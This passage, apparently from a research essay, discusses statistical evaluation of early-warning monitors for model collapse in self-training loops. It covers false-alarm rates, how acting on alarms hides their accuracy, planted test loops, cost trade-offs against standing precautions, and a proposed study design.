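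An alarm that is right 14% of the time can still be useful, because raising the estimated risk from 1% to 14% could justify a further test, even if it may not justify stopping a training run. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first, a second alarm raises the risk to 72%, but requiring both alarms lowers the detection rate to 64%. Two signals computed from the same model are unlikely to be fully independent.

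It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per generation or per run. If the rate is 5% per generation and errors are independent, about 40% of healthy loops would trigger at least one false alarm within ten generations. Keeping the rate at 5% for the whole ten-generation run requires about 0.5% per generation.

### How many runs are enough

With *n* healthy runs, the 95% margin of error for a false-alarm rate *f* is about

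1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*).

Confirming a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 456 control runs, and confirming it to within 1 point takes about 1,825. Showing only that the rate is below 5% can take as few as 59 control runs, provided none of them produces a false alarm.

The published results are far less precise:

| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detections reported by Zhang | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
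| Detections reported by Wang | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| False alarms reported by Wang | 1 of 11 | 0.2% to 41% |

If a signal detects five collapses out of five, the lower limit on its detection rate is 0.025^(1/5), or about 48%, because a signal with that rate would get a perfect score only 2.5% of the time. A signal that misses half of all collapses could therefore plausibly have detected all five. The intervals also assume that the runs are independent. Runs that share a data set, a model and most of their settings provide less evidence about other loops than the same number of independent runs would.

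### When acting on an alarm destroys the evidence

An operator who responds successfully to an alarm removes the failure that would have confirmed it.

Medicine has the same problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a hospital system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. Once a doctor gives extra treatment, nobody can observe whether the estimate was right.

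Responding to alarms can make them look much less accurate than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 alarms would be followed by a collapse if no one intervened, and an operator intervenes after 90 of the 100, always successfully. Of the ten loops left alone, eight collapse. Someone who counts collapses after all 100 alarms would conclude that the alarm is right 8% of the time instead of 80%.

If the operator picked those ten loops at random, the operator can correct the count by letting each loop stand for ten alarms, so the eight collapses represent 80 of the 100 alarms. But an estimate from ten loops has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Leaving a random half of the loops untreated would reduce it to about 11 points. If the operator instead left alone the loops that looked least serious, perhaps only three would collapse, and the same correction would give 30% instead of 80%.

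Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated this problem for a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors arrange more follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk, which can prevent the predicted return. In the simulations, the program's accuracy dropped suddenly after 500 patients. A monitor that ignored the doctors' influence detected the drop fastest in some settings and was among the slowest in others.

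Randomising the treatment sped up detection when the drop affected patients on the treatment doctors rarely chose, and slowed it when the drop affected those on the usual one, because randomisation moved patients from the usual treatment to the rarer one. The most sensitive method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of several patient groups. It worked about equally well with and without randomisation, but without it the method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. This is a reason for monitors of AI loops to report a probability of collapse rather than only an alarm, so that people can compare the probability with how often collapse occurs.

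### Ways to recover the evidence

Researchers can test a warning more cleanly in small models than in hospitals because they can copy the model. When the alarm sounds, they can give one copy more fresh data and let another continue training as before. The second copy shows whether the alarm was right, and comparing the two shows whether the fresh data helped. A third copy, given fresh data two generations later, would show how quickly the chance of repair declines.

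The University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* describes a similar comparison using whole lakes. Researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake and stopped when its condition crossed limits they had set beforehand. The algae soon declined. They kept adding nutrients to a second lake, where a large bloom formed, and added none to a third. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. This is rare evidence that acting on a warning can work, but each treatment was tested on only one lake, so existing differences between the lakes could explain some of the result.

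For a large model, a developer could run the monitor in shadow mode, recording its alarms without showing them to the people in charge of training. This preserves the evidence about accuracy but means accepting failures that the alarms might have prevented. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that the accuracy of silent alarms also doesn't show how many bad outcomes active ones would prevent, because a real alarm would have changed all the data that came after it.

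Planted loops of known strength are a safer test for a system in use. A developer picks a harmless rare word and keeps texts containing it twice as often when selecting the model's output for training. If 40% of the training data are the model's own text and the next model copies word frequencies exactly, the gain is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. At 60%, it is 1.2. Relative to its normal frequency, the word becomes this common:

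| Generation | Gain 0.8 | Gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

With a gain of 0.8, the word levels off at three times its normal frequency, while with a gain of 1.2 it keeps spreading until it is no longer rare. A good monitor should distinguish the two cases early, and one that reacts to any increase would raise an alarm in both cases. The people running the monitor must not know which word to look for, because that would make the test far too easy.

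### When is monitoring better than a standing precaution?

Michael Pace, who led the lake experiment, said that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start" than to rely on the alarm (quoted in University of Virginia, 2017). The equivalent for a training loop is to keep the share of fresh data permanently high. In Zhang's experiment, a constant share of fresh data did at least as well as the monitor.

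The choice depends on costs. Take the detector from the earlier example, and suppose that a collapse costs $1 million, a response to an alarm $20,000 and the monitor itself $1,000 per period. With no protection, the expected loss is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000 per period. With monitoring, the expected costs are:

- $1,000 for the monitor;
- $1,150 for responses, since 5.75% of periods trigger an alarm;
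- $2,000 for the one collapse in five that the monitor misses.

The total is $4,150, assuming that every response to a correct alarm succeeds. A precaution that reliably prevents collapse is the better choice if it costs less than that. If a collapse cost $10 million, the total would rise to $22,150, almost all of it from missed collapses. A precaution is therefore worth more when the failure it prevents is worse. Monitoring makes most sense when precautions are expensive, responses are cheap and reliable, and detection is good. A developer can also take a precaution and use the monitor to check that it still works.

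### A feasible study

A study of 1,000 loops of 12 generations each could test the main signals on small models. Zhang's set-up is a reasonable starting point: a compact language model trained on children's stories, two passes through the data per generation, 2,000 fixed prompts for measuring entropy, and a sampling temperature of 0.7.

| Stage | Healthy loops | Failing loops | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
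| Pilot | 40 | 40 | Find suitable settings and measure how long repairs take |
| Calibration | 200 | 100 | Set the alarm levels |
| Test | 460 | 160 | Measure false alarms and detections |

Before training starts, the researchers add 400 invented facts to the stories, mentioning each only rarely. A loop counts as an overt failure when its accuracy on these facts is at least 20 percentage points below generation 0's for two generations in a row. With 400 questions, the standard error of this difference is at most 3.5 points, so chance alone would hardly ever produce a failure. This definition favours neither entropy nor perplexity.

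The fresh-data shares range from 0% to 40%, with some loops at 100% as controls without feedback. Most loops should use settings at which some loops fail and others survive. If every failing loop had no fresh data and every healthy one had 40%, the fresh-data share alone would predict the outcome perfectly, and a signal could not improve the prediction. Because the outcomes can't be known in advance, the team adds loops in batches, without looking at the signals, until it has the planned numbers of failing and healthy loops. At least 100 of the healthy test loops should narrow for a harmless reason, such as a move to stories about one subject, and the team should report the results for this group separately.

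The alarm rules are calibrated on two kinds of collapse: repetitive text caused by a low temperature, and facts lost because the synthetic data sets are small. Half of the failing test loops collapse in these ways. The other half fail in ways not used in calibration, either because a high temperature makes the text incoherent or because a faulty filter discards good stories.

The team compares five candidate signals (entropy on fixed prompts, representation drift, rare-word share, the spectral measure and distance from the starting model) with three baselines: a rise in perplexity on human text, the number of generations completed, and a forecast based only on temperature and fresh-data share. For each signal and baseline, the team sets the threshold so that the alarm goes off at some point in 10 of the 200 healthy calibration loops. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold could be from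 about 2% to 8%, which is why the test needs so many new controls.

The main outcome is the share of failing test loops in which the alarm comes at least two generations before overt failure, or earlier if repairs take longer than that in the pilot. If each of five signals has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The team therefore chooses one main signal after calibration and publishes a digest of the complete analysis plan before the test.

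In the first 80 test loops with an alarm, the team also makes two copies of the model. One copy gets extra fresh data immediately, and the second gets it two generations later. The original continues without the extra data and counts towards the main outcome. If the team gave the same treatment to loops of the same age without an alarm, the comparison would show whether adding data after an alarm works better than adding it at a random time.

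Experimenters should keep all the generated text so that others can later test new signals. In Wang's experiments, for example, one could have monitored how much of the spread in rewards came from the harmful bonus, but the runs recorded only averages. If one generation takes ten minutes on one graphics processor, the 12,000 generations would take 2,000 hours, or a little over four days on 20 processors, plus the time for the treated copies.

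### Which results would count for or against a warning

The claim would have strong support if the main signal caught at least 60% of failing loops in time, with a false-alarm rate near 5%, and beat the best simple rule by 10 points or more. The same should hold for the new kinds of collapse, and early treatment should save more loops than late treatment. If the signal and the simple rule disagree on 30% of the failing loops, the margin of error for the difference is about 8.5 points. An observed difference of zero would then rule out a 10-point advantage and refute the claim that the signal is worth the extra effort, at least in loops like these. For the 80 loops with new kinds of collapse, the margin is about 12 points, so only a large advantage could be distinguished from chance.

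Some results would support only a narrower claim. A signal that worked only on familiar kinds of collapse could still protect against those. A signal that gave timely warnings but did no better than perplexity would work, but it would be unnecessary.

Mullett lists four findings that would weaken his hypothesis about gain, persistence and diversity: collapses that occur without the three signals, frequent signals without a collapse, other detectors that catch the same collapses without using the signals, and disagreement between reasonable ways of measuring them. The first two are missed failures and false alarms. The third is weaker evidence, since two different signals can both be valid. The fourth is a useful check for any signal, because a warning that appears under only one definition of diversity may be a product of that definition.

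Even a clear success would leave much unknown about frontier models, the most capable ones. A threshold from a small model probably wouldn't carry over, and nobody knows whether the signals would. Developers also change their data and methods with every generation, so a shift in entropy could have many causes. They would learn very slowly from experience, since a company that trained four generations a year, each with a 1% risk of collapse, would expect one collapse in 25 years.

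Reinforcement learning offers more evidence, because developers do many runs and some fail. A developer could test a fixed warning rule on its past runs, as long as it included the successful ones. But staff stop runs that look bad, so the records can't show which of those would have recovered. The developer could find out for some of them by letting a random few of the cheaper ones continue.
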